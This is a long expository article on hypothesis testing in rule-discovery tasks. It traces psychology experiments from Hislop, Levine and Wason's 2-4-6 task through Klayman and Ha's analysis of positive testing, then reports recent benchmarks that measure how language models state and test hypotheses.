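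Hislop wanted to know whether people ever sort cards entirely by a rule they already have in mind. In what he calls *verbal control*, the person forms the rule before seeing the card and then uses only the cues the rule mentions. When people state their rule after choosing, a match between the rule and the choice could be the result of verbal control. They could equally have got the rule from something on the card, or chosen first and then found a rule to justify the choice.

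A close fit between predicted and actual scores doesn't show that people used their stated rules to sort, either. The student who goes by the number of animals might say "single animals go in A" each time. That rule describes the cue and would predict the score, but the student could have thought of it only when asked. A large gap is more informative, because people who sort only by the rules they state can't consistently do better than those rules allow.

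Students contradicted their own rule on only 1.8 percent of trials, but 90.2 percent of those choices were correct. Whatever guided them was evidently better than the rule they gave. However, the students stated their rules after hearing whether they were right, which may have affected what they said. Someone who has just heard "wrong" has to defend a choice they know was a mistake, and may not put much thought into doing so.

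### Stating the rule before seeing the card

In a second experiment, Hislop gave the same cards to 30 new students, who chose from a printed list of five rules instead of making up their own. Each rule covered every card, such as "all animals upright" for A and "some animals upside down" for B, so it was clear how to score it. One rule was correct throughout, and the other four sorted the cards no better than chance. Half the students chose a rule and then sorted two cards, while the other half sorted two cards and then chose a rule that would put both in the right category. Hislop gave feedback only after the students had done both.

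| | Rule after sorting | Rule before sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that contradicted the rule | 22.7% | 4.7% |
| Sorted correctly, other choices only | 61.2% | 52.6% |
| Predicted from the chosen rules | 55.2% | 53.6% |

The gap appeared only among students who sorted first. The other group showed no gap partly because people who pick a rule before they see a card, and then follow it, will on average score what the rule predicts. The missing gap therefore confirms that Hislop's predictions were accurate. The students in this group seldom contradicted the rules they had chosen, which is evidence that they were using them. Some may have switched to another rule when they saw a card, but frequent switching should have produced more contradictions.

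The students who sorted first also sorted more accurately overall. They placed an average of 71.0 out of 120 cards correctly, compared with 62.7 for the others and 60 expected by chance. But they chose the correct rule only 13.3 times in 60 on average, barely above the 12 expected by chance.

But Hislop had made the correct rule hard to recognise. He told the students that it might change from one pair of cards to the next, and he said "wrong" 40 percent of the times they chose it. Students could also have been using a helpful cue that wasn't on the list, such as whether there were more than two animals, with no way to report it. The students in the first experiment could say whatever they liked, and their rules fell short too, so the two experiments together make a better case than either does alone.

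They don't show how much the students could have reported under patient questioning, and Hislop does not claim to have shown learning without awareness. He suggests that people look at a card differently when they have to describe it than when they only have to sort it. Someone preparing a description may attend to what people usually mention, such as which animal is on the card, and miss cues that would help them sort it. This would also explain why asking for the rule first held people back.

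People can also be better at recognising everyday categories than at describing them. In his 1970 thesis, Hislop mentions 20 volunteers who had to sort pictures using only their own verbal description of what makes something a chair. They did badly, although they presumably had no trouble recognising chairs.

### Levine's blank trials

The psychologist Marvin Levine found a way to identify people's hypotheses without asking for them, which he used in *Hypothesis behavior by humans during discrimination learning* (1966). It relies on *blank trials*, in which a person makes a choice but isn't told whether it was right. Without feedback, the person has little reason to change hypotheses, so their choices on several blank trials in a row should all reflect the same one.

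Suppose the experimenter shows pairs of letters that differ in size (large or small), shape (X or T), colour (black or white) and whether they have a line under them. The two letters in a pair are opposites in every respect, and the person has to pick the correct one. If the hidden rule depends on a single value, such as "large" or "black", there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible hypotheses. Over four pairs, a person can choose left or right in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different ways. The experimenter arranges the pairs so that each hypothesis leads to a different sequence of choices. These four pairs would work:

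| Pair | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large black X, no line | Small white T, line |
| 2 | Large white X, line | Small black T, no line |
| 3 | Large black T, line | Small white X, no line |
| 4 | Small black X, line | Large white T, no line |

Someone who thinks the answer is "large" will choose left, left, left, right. All eight hypotheses have their own sequence:

| Hypothesis | Choices | Opposite hypothesis | Choices |
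|---|---|---|---|
| Large | L L L R | Small | R R R L |
| X | L L R L | T | R R L R |
| Black | L R L L | White | R L R R |
| Line | R L L L | No line | L R R R |

The other eight sequences, such as L L R R, match none of the hypotheses, so a person choosing at random will produce a matching sequence half the time. The experimenter needs to see matches far more often than that to conclude that people are following hypotheses.

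*Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) describes Levine's 1966 experiment. Participants heard "right" or "wrong" on the first of 16 trials and on every fifth trial after that, with four blank trials in between. Levine set the feedback in advance, regardless of what participants chose. Each piece of feedback eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses, so a perfect learner would narrow eight hypotheses to four, then two, then one.

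Levine used the blank trials to estimate how many hypotheses people were still choosing among. The number fell nearly as fast as it would for a perfect learner. This counted against a popular theory of the time that people forget everything after a mistake and pick a new hypothesis from the full set. Levine also found that people who had heard "right" more often were more likely to hold the correct hypothesis after three rounds, so they must have been learning from their successes as well as their mistakes.

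In an earlier experiment, from 1963, Levine gave people a series of problems, some of which were tests made up of four blank trials (trials without feedback). Colour was the answer to the first 12 problems, and people increasingly chose by colour on the tests. After the answer changed to the letter's shape, they soon chose by shape about half the time. They were evidently starting new problems with hypotheses that had worked on earlier ones.

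Halff (1971), in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals*, gives the rates Levine observed with eight attributes instead of four. About 91 percent of the blank-trial sequences matched a hypothesis, whereas random choices would again have matched half the time. Some of those matches may have been accidental. If the 9 percent that didn't match all came from random choices, random choices probably produced another 9 percent that did match, leaving about 82 percent that reflect a real hypothesis.

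The method did well on a harder test, predicting a person's next choice. People's choices on the next trial with feedback matched their apparent hypothesis about 95 percent of the time. They kept the hypothesis about 94 percent of the time after hearing "right" and dropped it about 99 percent of the time after hearing "wrong".

Halff got similar results from 40 students and used the method to study how people recover from mistakes. Some students saw the correct figure again when they heard "wrong", and others had to remember it. Among those who had to remember it, 11 to 13 percent of the hypotheses they held before their last mistake contradicted the feedback they had just received, compared with 2 to 3 percent among those who saw it again. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from forgetting what had been on the screen.

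### Where blank trials fall short

A hypothesis in Levine's sense is a pattern of choices and need not involve words. Blank trials can therefore show that a person is choosing as though the answer were "large", but not that they would say so if asked. Kenoyer traces this use of "hypothesis" to a psychologist who applied it in 1932 to rats that kept favouring one side in an experiment.

People can also learn without making choices along the way that show it. In a 1969 experiment by Chumbley that Kenoyer describes, some participants didn't respond at all while they were receiving feedback, then made no mistakes on the test that followed.

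The method can also detect only the hypotheses that the experimenter listed in advance. With the four pairs above, a person who picks whichever letter has at least two of the features "large", "X" and "black" would choose left every time. That sequence matches nothing on the list, so the person would appear to be guessing. One careless choice has the same effect, because it turns any of the eight matching sequences into one that matches nothing. A change of mind can be even more misleading. A person who goes by "large" for the first two pairs and by "X" for the next two will choose left, left, right, left, just as someone who used "X" throughout would.

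High rates of matching may also depend on training. Halff's students had 12 practice problems and recited the possible attribute values before starting the eight-attribute problems. They earned eight cents for every series of blank trials without a mistake, and Halff told them that mixing solutions within a series would lead to at least one mistake. This is close to telling people to hold one hypothesis at a time. The results show that people can work this way, but they are a poor guide to what people do without practice or such instructions. Halff notes that after a mistake, untrained people in other experiments seemed to lose what they had learned, whereas Levine's practised participants kept much of it.

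Another complaint is that blank trials reveal only one hypothesis when people may be considering several. DePalma (1971), in *Hypothesis Sampling and Information Processing in Concept Identification*, describes an alternative that Kornreich tried in 1968. Participants had eight buttons, each labelled with a hypothesis, and after each piece of feedback they indicated which hypotheses could still be correct. Kornreich found no significant difference in performance between this method and blank trials. DePalma suspected that the buttons had helped people keep track of the hypotheses, and preferred to ask an open question: "How did you make that choice?"

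DePalma asked 96 students for their hypothesis, half of them after every trial and the rest once per four-trial problem. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many problems they solved. Asking about a rule evidently doesn't always interfere with learning, at least when the question comes after the choice and the attributes are as simple as colour and size. Contrary to the usual picture of hypothesis testing, students sometimes changed their hypothesis after hearing "right", went back to ones they had used before, or adopted ones that contradicted the feedback. Levine's practised participants rarely changed their hypothesis after a success. DePalma's students may have had less practice at sticking to one hypothesis, or the question may have revealed changes that blank trials miss.

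Berger (1974), in *Measures of Information Processing in Concept Identification*, developed another method that could show several hypotheses at once. Most of the 34 students tried to track every attribute at the same time, while some began with only a few. Students made mistakes in using the feedback after both successes and failures. No existing theory explained the results in detail, although individual students' behavior fitted parts of different theories.

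In *Higher order dimensions in concept identification*, Schlag-Rey and Suppes considered blank trials too limited because they allow for so few hypotheses. In their more complex task, people who solved the problem and people who didn't changed their hypotheses in similar ways from one trial to the next, and the two groups tended to diverge only over the whole task. Neither the number of mistakes nor the specific content of the feedback was a major factor in whether people learned the concept. Schlag-Rey and Suppes suggest that people were choosing from families of related hypotheses instead of from one long list.

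## The tests people choose in the 2-4-6 task

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose the cards and people sorted them. In the 2-4-6 task, which researchers now also give to language models, people make up their own cases, so the experimenter can see how they test a hypothesis as well as which one they hold.

Wason told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about how three numbers are related. To find the rule, the students wrote other sets of three numbers, called triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. They wrote their reason for choosing each triple next to it before hearing the answer. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

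The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right the first time. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, usually a narrower one such as "increasing in intervals of two", and one student never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten got it right on their second attempt, nine announced at least one more wrong rule, and three made no second attempt.

The six successful students tried an average of 8 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who went wrong. The six heard "no" to an average of 21 percent of their triples, compared with 4 percent for the 22. The instructions may have encouraged students to stop early, since they asked for as few triples as possible, but the six had the same instructions.

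### What the written reasons add

Wason used the written reasons to measure how far students looked beyond their own ideas. He compared each reason with the triple it was written for and with every later triple, then divided the number of conflicts by the number of matches. One 19-year-old student wrote four triples before announcing that two is added each time:

| Triple | Reason | Matches | Conflicts |
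|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Two added each time | 4 | 0 |
| 14-16-18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | 2 | 1 |
| 20-22-24 | Same reason | 1 | 1 |
| 1-3-5 | Two added to the preceding number | 1 | 0 |

Both conflicts come from the last triple, which isn't made up of even numbers. Counted this way, her index is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The 22 students whose first rule was wrong had a mean index of 0.24, and 15 of them never wrote a triple that conflicted with any of their reasons. The six whose first rule was right had a mean of 1.79, so their conflicts usually outnumbered their matches.

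People who try more triples can score higher on the index, because each reason then has more later triples to conflict with. Someone whose triples always fit the reason written beside them can score at most 1.5 with four triples, but 3.5 with eight. This explains only part of the difference between the six students and the 22. The six scored about half of the maximum for their average number of triples, and the 22 scored less than a fifth of theirs.

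The reasons also show where the wrong rules came from. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student wrote for their first triple reappeared as at least part of the first rule they announced. Unlike Mara, who made up her rule when she looked through her pile of cards, these students can't have made up the whole rule when they announced it. Their triples also mostly fit the rule. Together, the reasons and the triples are good evidence that the students held the hypothesis while they were testing. But Wason had no comparison group that worked without writing reasons, and having to write one may have tied some students to an idea they would otherwise have dropped.

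Students may also have announced a rule to find out whether it was right, since the experimenter's answer gave them more information than any triple could. Wason thought it unlikely that some found this easier than looking for a counterexample, because counterexamples are easy to construct. Students who announced only one wrong rule were very surprised to hear that it was wrong, so they probably believed it. Those who announced several may have been less sure of the later ones.

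### One rule in different words

Students didn't always give up a rule when they heard it was wrong. Of the 31 triples they wrote immediately after announcing a wrong rule, 16 still fit that rule. Three students kept announcing the same rule in different words. In three cases, a student reworded a rejected rule without trying another triple first.

One student announced that the rule was to take a number, double it for the second number and triple it for the third. After hearing that this was wrong, the student tried five more triples, from 14-28-42 to 50-100-150, all of which fit the rejected rule. The student then announced that the second number is double the first and two-thirds of the third. Both versions allow exactly the triples of the form *a*, 2*a*, 3*a*, so by Klayman and Ha's standard the student had announced the same rule twice.

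The 19-year-old in the table is a harder case. After her first rule failed, she announced these three in turn:

- The middle number is the mean of the other two.
- The difference between neighbouring numbers is the same.
- The same number is added each time.

All three rules allow the same increasing triples, but they differ on others. The triple 9-7-5 fits the rule about the mean but not the rule about adding, if the number added has to be positive. Wason points out that 5-7-5 fits the rule about differences but not the one about the mean. Before she switched from the mean to differences, she had tried only increasing triples, which could not distinguish those two rules. Then she tried 12-8-4 and was told "no". Her next rule, about adding, excludes that triple, so this time the new wording was a new hypothesis.

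Wason could not tell whether she saw these differences. She may have thought the rules were unrelated, or that they were the same and the experimenter wanted a particular wording. Anyone who thought the experimenter wanted a particular wording would have had good reason to reword a rejected rule.

Wason's own explanation is that such students could change their description of a concept but not the concept itself, and mistook the new description for a new rule. He compares them to people who blame a failed spell on its pronunciation. One student's notes fit this explanation. She had announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. Next to a new triple, she wrote that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule for increasing triples. Beside the next two triples, she wrote "to test this theory".

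Differently worded rules can allow the same triples, so a researcher who counts them as different hypotheses will overestimate how many ideas people have tried. Comparing the rules' extensions (the sets of triples they allow) avoids that mistake, but two people with equivalent rules may still test them differently. Someone who thinks of "the same difference" may be more likely to try a decreasing triple than someone who thinks of "adding the same number".

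### Which tests can expose a wrong hypothesis

A *positive test* is a case that should fit the hidden rule if the learner's hypothesis is right. A *negative test* is a case that should not. Suppose a learner believes that the rule is "increasing by two" and tries these triples:

| Triple | Kind of test | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Positive | Yes | The hypothesis survives |
| 1-5-20 | Negative | Yes | The hypothesis is refuted |
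| 6-4-2 | Negative | No | The hypothesis survives |

Like the red circles in the card task, triples such as 8-10-12 fit both the learner's hypothesis and the hidden rule, so they can't expose the mistake. The triple 1-5-20 can, because it fits the hidden rule but not the hypothesis. The learner expected the "no" to 6-4-2, so that answer doesn't refute "increasing by two", though it does rule out some other ideas, such as "any three even numbers". In this task, only an unexpected "yes" can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow.

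Klayman and Ha show that this depends on how the hypothesis is related to the hidden rule. There are five possibilities, illustrated here with the hypothesis "increasing by two":

| Relation | Example of a hidden rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes, with 1-5-20 |
| The two partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes, with 1-3-5 | Yes, with 4-6-2 |
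| The hypothesis is too broad | Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Yes, with 1-3-5 | No |
| The two have nothing in common | Decreasing numbers | Yes, with any positive test | Yes, with 6-4-2 |
| The two are the same | Increasing by two | No | No |

The fourth relation can't arise if the learner's hypothesis fits 2-4-6, because that example also fits the hidden rule. In the fifth, there is no mistake to find, but the learner can't be sure of that without trying every possible triple.

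If the hidden rule had been "consecutive even numbers, increasing", negative tests alone would never have exposed the mistake, but a single positive test such as 1-3-5 could have. Under the rule Wason chose, only a negative test could expose it. Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know which kind of test could reveal their mistake.

### Why positive tests usually make sense

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses, and Wason saw his task as a small-scale version of science. Klayman and Ha agree that refutations are valuable but dispute that negative tests are the best way to find them. The case most likely to refute a hypothesis is often one that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is correct.

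Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it picks out 10 people, six of whom are sick. The hypothesis wrongly includes four healthy people and misses four sick ones. Testing one of the 10 people it picks out will expose a mistake 40 percent of the time, while testing one of the other 990 will do so only 0.4 percent of the time, because only four of them are sick.

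More generally, let *p* be the share of all cases that fit the hidden rule, and suppose that the hypothesis covers the same share. Then

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If *p* is below one half, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly form hypotheses about fairly rare things, such as a disease, and seldom take seriously a hypothesis that covers far too many or far too few cases. Under those conditions, positive testing is a good habit, even if people don't know why it works.

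Which cases to test also depends on which mistakes are worse. An employer may worry more about hiring somebody incompetent than about turning down a good candidate, and should then check on the people expected to do well. For a dangerous infectious disease, missed cases may be worse than false alarms, which is a reason to test people expected to be healthy.

Wason's hidden rule also covers a minority of cases. Of the million triples that can be made from the numbers 1 to 100, 161,700 are in increasing order, or about one in six. Only 96 of those increase by two, so the hypothesis that the numbers must increase by two is far too narrow. Every triple that fits this hypothesis also fits the rule, so a positive test can never refute it. A negative test chosen at random would refute it about 16 percent of the time.

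"Increasing by two" is nevertheless a sensible first guess. If the experimenter had drawn 2-4-6 at random from the triples that fit the rule, the size principle would favour "increasing by two" over "increasing" by nearly 1,700 to 1. Wason instead picked an example that suggested narrower rules. *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005) describes an experiment by Van der Henst and colleagues that supports this explanation. People who believed that the pattern in the example arose by chance were less inclined to form overly narrow hypotheses. Gale and Ball point out that this explains where the first hypothesis comes from, but not why people fail to refute it.

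The task also prevents people from using half of the strategy that Klayman and Ha describe. Outside the laboratory, people can often examine known examples as well as predicted ones. A doctor can check whether patients known to have a disease fit a hypothesis about it. In Wason's task, the only example people are given is 2-4-6. If they could ask for more, they might be given 3-4-19, which would disprove "increasing by two".

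### Getting people to consider an alternative

Wason thought that people could refute a rule without having another one in mind, simply by changing a triple that had worked so that it no longer fit their rule. Later researchers have studied whether giving people an alternative rule helps.

Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, argue that people often do this already. Somebody who suspects the rule is "even numbers" may suppose for the moment that it is "odd numbers" and try 3-5-7. A "yes" then refutes "even numbers". But if the person wrote "odd numbers" as the reason, an experimenter may record a positive test and conclude that the person was only looking for confirmation. Farris and Revlin concluded from their experiments that undergraduates used this strategy when they had to come up with hypotheses themselves, but looked for counterexamples directly when they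 only had to evaluate hypotheses.

One of Wason's six successful students may have been doing something similar. She had tried increasing even numbers and then wrote "even numbers decreasing in two's" beside 6-4-2. But the strategy doesn't easily explain the students who went wrong. Wason compared each triple with earlier reasons as well as its own, so a switch from "even numbers" to "odd numbers" would have counted as a conflict. Of the 22 students, 15 had none.

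Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) introduced a version of the task in which people have to discover two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. The experimenter calls a triple DAX if its numbers are in increasing order, as in 2-4-6, and MED otherwise. Logically, this is the original task with new names for "yes" and "no". Yet *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006) reports that it raises the success rate from about 20 percent to over 60 percent.

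Klayman and Ha report that people given the DAX/MED version make even fewer negative tests than usual. Participants treat DAX and MED as two separate hypotheses and try positive tests of both. Someone might think DAX means "increasing in equal steps" and MED means "increasing in unequal steps". To test the MED hypothesis, they try 1-5-20. The experimenter answers "DAX", which refutes both their MED hypothesis and their DAX hypothesis.

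Wharton, Cheng and Wickens proposed this explanation, but there are several others. One is that people pay too little attention to the word "no", so the neutral name MED makes the same information easier to use. Gale and Ball tested this by asking people to find two rules but labelling triples "fits" and "does not fit". People still did better than in the one-rule task, so the names can't be the main reason. Another possible explanation is that people try more triples when they are looking for two rules, but the advantage remains when everyone has to try the same number.

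Gale and Ball's own explanation is that people need to notice the contrast between increasing and decreasing numbers. In their 2005 experiment, 43 students did the DAX and MED version, tried ten triples and then had one guess at the rules. All of them saw 2-4-6 as an example of DAX, but the example of MED was 6-4-2 for 23 students and 4-4-4 for the other 20. The DAX rule was found by 17 students in the 6-4-2 group and only 4 in the 4-4-4 group, where some of the others guessed "three different numbers".

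Nobody found the rule without trying at least one decreasing triple, but 12 of the 33 students who tried one still failed. Some decreasing examples of MED also seem to work better than others. In a later experiment, Gale and Ball (2012, *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*) also used 9-8-1, which differs from 2-4-6 in spacing as well as direction. The success rate was about 34 percent with 9-8-1, compared with about 75 percent with 6-4-2.

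The triple 6-4-2, which can't refute "increasing by two", can still help people find the right rule by drawing their attention to the order of the numbers. It is less clear how far this explains results in the ordinary DAX and MED version, because an experimenter who puts 6-4-2 next to 2-4-6 gives people a strong hint. However, Gale and Ball found that people looking for two rules were much more likely to come up with a decreasing triple themselves.

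The 2005 results also show that people can state the right rule without having properly tested it. To rule out "increasing in equal steps", a student had to try an increasing triple with unequal steps. The 21 successful students tried an average of 0.71 such triples, so at least six of them tried none. Those six or more students announced the correct rule even though everything they had seen still fit the narrower one, perhaps because the order of the numbers had come to seem more important than the spacing. Unsuccessful students tried nearly as many of these triples, 0.64 on average, which also counts against the idea that the two-rule version is easier because of them.

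Asking people for any alternative they like seems to help less. Freedman (1992), in *Scientific Induction*, asked some students to state one hypothesis for each triple and others to state two. They worked alone or in groups of four, and the hidden rule was "any three different numbers". Those who stated two hypotheses tried fewer triples, 10.5 on average compared with 16.1, but were not significantly more likely to find the rule. With only 12 individuals or groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a second hypothesis may be of little use if it is as narrow as the first. For example, someone could test "increasing by two" against "consecutive even numbers", but both rules are wrong.

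Telling people to think in opposites gives them a way to find more useful alternatives. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, found that people trained to do this discovered Wason's rule more often than people without training. But the training also made them list the properties of 2-4-6, which might have helped by itself.

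The same researchers separated the two in a second experiment, which they report in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025). They divided 180 people into three equal groups and allowed everyone three attempts at announcing the rule:

| Instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| List a property of 2-4-6, then try a triple with the opposite property | 78% |
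| List a property of 2-4-6, then try a triple with that property | 38% |
| No special instructions | 37% |

People without special instructions tried the most triples before each announcement, so the number of triples doesn't explain why the group that used opposites succeeded. That group repeated itself less, and tried decreasing triples sooner and more often than the other two groups, but it was no more likely to vary the spacing between the numbers. Branchini and colleagues suggest that the method works because people can keep looking for confirmation. Someone who thinks that the numbers must increase tries a decreasing triple expecting it not to fit the rule.

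However, the instructions that mentioned opposites also taught people how to eliminate a property, which the other groups were not taught. Using shapes as an example, the experimenter explained that if a set with curved sides still fits the rule, then straight sides can't be part of the rule. The group that only listed properties was told to try triples that had those properties, which encourages positive tests. To find out how much the opposites contribute, researchers would need another group that learns to change one property at a time without any mention of opposites.

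## How language models test hypotheses about hidden rules

Researchers can give Wason's task to a language model almost unchanged, because the model can write triples and read the answers as text. In WILT, a test that Banatt and colleagues published in 2024, a model could try up to 30 triples before guessing the hidden rule. No model found more than 26 percent of the 50 rules. A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model kept one wrong hypothesis throughout or tried a dozen and lost track of them. Later researchers have therefore made models state a hypothesis with each test they propose.

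### A rule before every triple

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, did this with eight models. The model sees a triple that fits the hidden rule and states what it thinks the rule is. It then proposes another triple, learns whether that one fits, and states a rule again, for 45 rounds. Several rules always fit the opening triple. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits these four, and each is the hidden rule in one of the games:

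- All three numbers are odd.
- The middle number is the largest.
- Some of the numbers are negative and some are not.
- At least one number is a multiple of 3.

Each model played 80 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, named the hidden rule in 58 of them, or 73 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, named it in nine, or 11 percent. All nine of GPT-4o's correct answers were first guesses, made before it tried any triple, so its tests never led it to the right rule. Only seven of Gemini's 58 correct answers were first guesses.

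Every model made more positive tests (triples that fit the rule it had just stated) than negative ones. Models that made relatively more negative tests also tended to find the rule more often. But three models that played both with and without a "thinking mode", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, don't fit this pattern:

| Model | Found the rule, without thinking | Found the rule, with thinking | Negative tests per positive test, without thinking | Negative tests per positive test, with thinking |
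|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking helped all three models even though they made fewer negative tests. This is possible because some positive tests are much more useful than others, a difference that the ratio of negative to positive tests doesn't measure. For example, a model whose hypothesis is "all odd" after seeing −9, 55, −71 might test 1, 5, 7. This positive test breaks the other three rules, so a "yes" would eliminate them and a "no" would refute "all odd". The triple −15, 25, −7 is also a positive test, but it fits all four rules, so the answer would be "yes" whichever one was hidden.

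Jhaveri and colleagues present their ratio as Wason's, but Wason's index also counted later triples, so the two can't be compared directly. A 19-year-old student in Wason's study would score 0 on the newer ratio for her first four triples, instead of 0.25 on Wason's index, because each triple fit the reason given beside it.

Unlike Wason's students, the models must state a rule every round and get no feedback on whether it is right. The definition of success also differs, since a game counts as a success if any rule the model states matches the hidden one, even if the model replaces that rule a round later.

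Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, decides whether an announcement matches, using notes on acceptable wordings and near misses. One of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with 198. Even this low error rate could matter, because a game can contain 45 announcements and one mistaken match is enough to turn a failure into a success.

### Prompts borrowed from experiments with people

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested two prompts based on methods that had helped people. One asked for two rules, DAX and MED, and the other told the model to pick a feature of an example and try a triple with the opposite feature. The six models run in thinking mode found 42 percent of the rules without these prompts and 56 percent with them, averaged over the two methods.

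Without thinking mode, the results were mixed. The average success rate of five models rose from 19 to 25 percent with the opposites prompt but fell to 13 percent when they had to find two rules. Gemini improved overall, but looking for two rules lowered its success on rules about odd numbers from 87 to 53 percent, while raising its success on rules about signs, such as "all positive", from 40 to 93 percent. Each of these four Gemini figures comes from only 15 games.

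The opposites prompt also includes an explanation of what to conclude from each answer, as did the experiment by Branchini and colleagues that inspired it. It has the model try triples that contradict its current idea as well as ones that fit it. The improvement may therefore not come from thinking in opposites.

A smaller experiment suggests that negative tests may not be the main reason the prompts work. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 rules that fit the opening triple, told them all 12 were equally likely, and allowed four tests. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models, but one model's success rate stayed at 79 percent and the other's rose only from 77 to 79. Jhaveri and colleagues think the task had become too easy for the prompt to help much. Another possible explanation is that thinking in opposites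 helps mainly by bringing other rules to mind, and the list already supplied those.

The best evidence that the choice of tests matters comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on turns in which the larger Qwen3-32B, following the opposites prompt, chose a triple, but not on turns in which it announced a rule. The smaller model's success rate on new rules rose from 21 to 59 percent without any special prompt. However, the training text included the larger model's reasoning before each triple, so the smaller model may have learned to form better hypotheses as well as choose better tests.

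### Does the model test the rule it states?

The ratio of negative to positive tests is meaningful only if the announced rule is the model's working hypothesis when it chooses the next triple. Jhaveri and colleagues checked this with 100 announcements from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. For each one, they reran the model ten times from the same point in the conversation and had Gemini judge whether the new announcements gave the same rule. On average, 82 percent of the repeats matched the original, and for 88 of the 100 announcements, most of the repeats did.

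This shows that the announcements weren't arbitrary, but not that they guided the tests, since a model could announce the same rule every time and choose its triples some other way. A more direct check would be to replace the announced rule in the conversation with a different one and see whether the model proposes different triples.

Thinking models may not always have tested the rule they had announced. After each turn, the game deletes the model's reasoning and keeps only its one-line answer, so the model reasons again when it chooses a triple and may arrive at a new hypothesis. Thinking models also answered in the wrong format on 36 to 47 percent of turns, most often by stating a rule when the game had asked for a triple. They may have been reconsidering the rule on those turns, in which case the one they had announced was already out of date.

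### Categories instead of numbers

The 2-4-6 task is very likely in models' training data, so Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words in *FALSIFYBENCH*. In one game, the model is given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" (a bat, a bird and a tarsier) and has to find the category "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, it can test three more items or guess the category. With every test, it has to state its current hypothesis and explain its choice of items. The new items prevent a model from recalling the answer, but a model trained on accounts of Wason's students may still have learned to doubt its first idea.

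The researchers chose the opening items from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, within the hidden one, so that models would start with a hypothesis that was too narrow. As in Wason's task, only a negative test can then expose the mistake.

In results published in June 2026, twelve models played 100 games each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, with 75 percent of its games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 percent. The best model that didn't reason before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41 percent. Reasoning alone wasn't enough to do well, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano won only 12 percent.

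Models that relied more on positive tests did worse. The rank correlation between success and reliance on positive tests was −0.779, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The same pattern appears within a single model, where differences in ability between models can't explain it. On average, 20 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50 percent in the games it lost. These games were designed to reward negative testing, so the results don't show that negative testing is better in general.

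The model that played each game also judged its own tests and guesses, in a separate conversation, and was sometimes wrong. A person checked one test and one guess from each game and found that most models had judged 85 to 95 percent of them correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear link between these errors and losing. But a model that is wrong on 10 percent of turns has a 57 percent chance of making at least one mistake in eight turns, and checking two turns would miss most of those mistakes. Wrong answers could therefore have caused more losses than the analysis suggests.

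### What the hypotheses reveal about a failure

The models stated a hypothesis with every test, and the researchers had GPT-5-Mini classify how each hypothesis related to the hidden rule, using the five relations that Klayman and Ha describe. For nearly every model, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, as the researchers intended. The researchers also counted how often a test refuted the hypothesis the model had stated. This happened in 59 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's tests but only 18 percent of Llama-4-Maverick's. Llama-4-Maverick relied heavily on guessing instead, making nearly seven guesses per game.

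In the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the share of its hypotheses that overlapped only partly with the hidden category was 27 percentage points higher than in the games it won. In 92 percent of the losses, it also proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling or number of syllables. Such rules may have led the model astray, but it may also have turned to them because it was already stuck.

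One of these lost games shows how much a final answer can hide. The opening items were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the hidden category was "artifact", meaning anything made by people. These are five of the model's tests:

| Turn | Stated hypothesis | Items tested | Do they fit the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Devices with electromagnetic coils | Capacitor, resistor, diode | Yes |
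| 3 | Electrical or electronic components | Gear, spring, pulley | Yes |
| 10 | Man-made parts of engineered systems | Rock, tree, river | No |
| 12 | Words containing the letter "o" | Chair, car, computer | Yes |
| 14 | Machines or devices, including their parts | Desk, sofa, lamp | Yes |

On turns 2 and 3, the model's hypothesis was too narrow, but the model tested items outside it and revised the hypothesis when they fit the rule. By turn 10, the hypothesis was close to the answer but still too narrow. Only testing a man-made object that wasn't part of a larger system, such as a chair, would have revealed this. The model tested natural objects instead. This was a negative test, but the hypothesis already predicted the "no" it received. On the next turn, the model guessed "man-made components of engineered systems" and was wrong.

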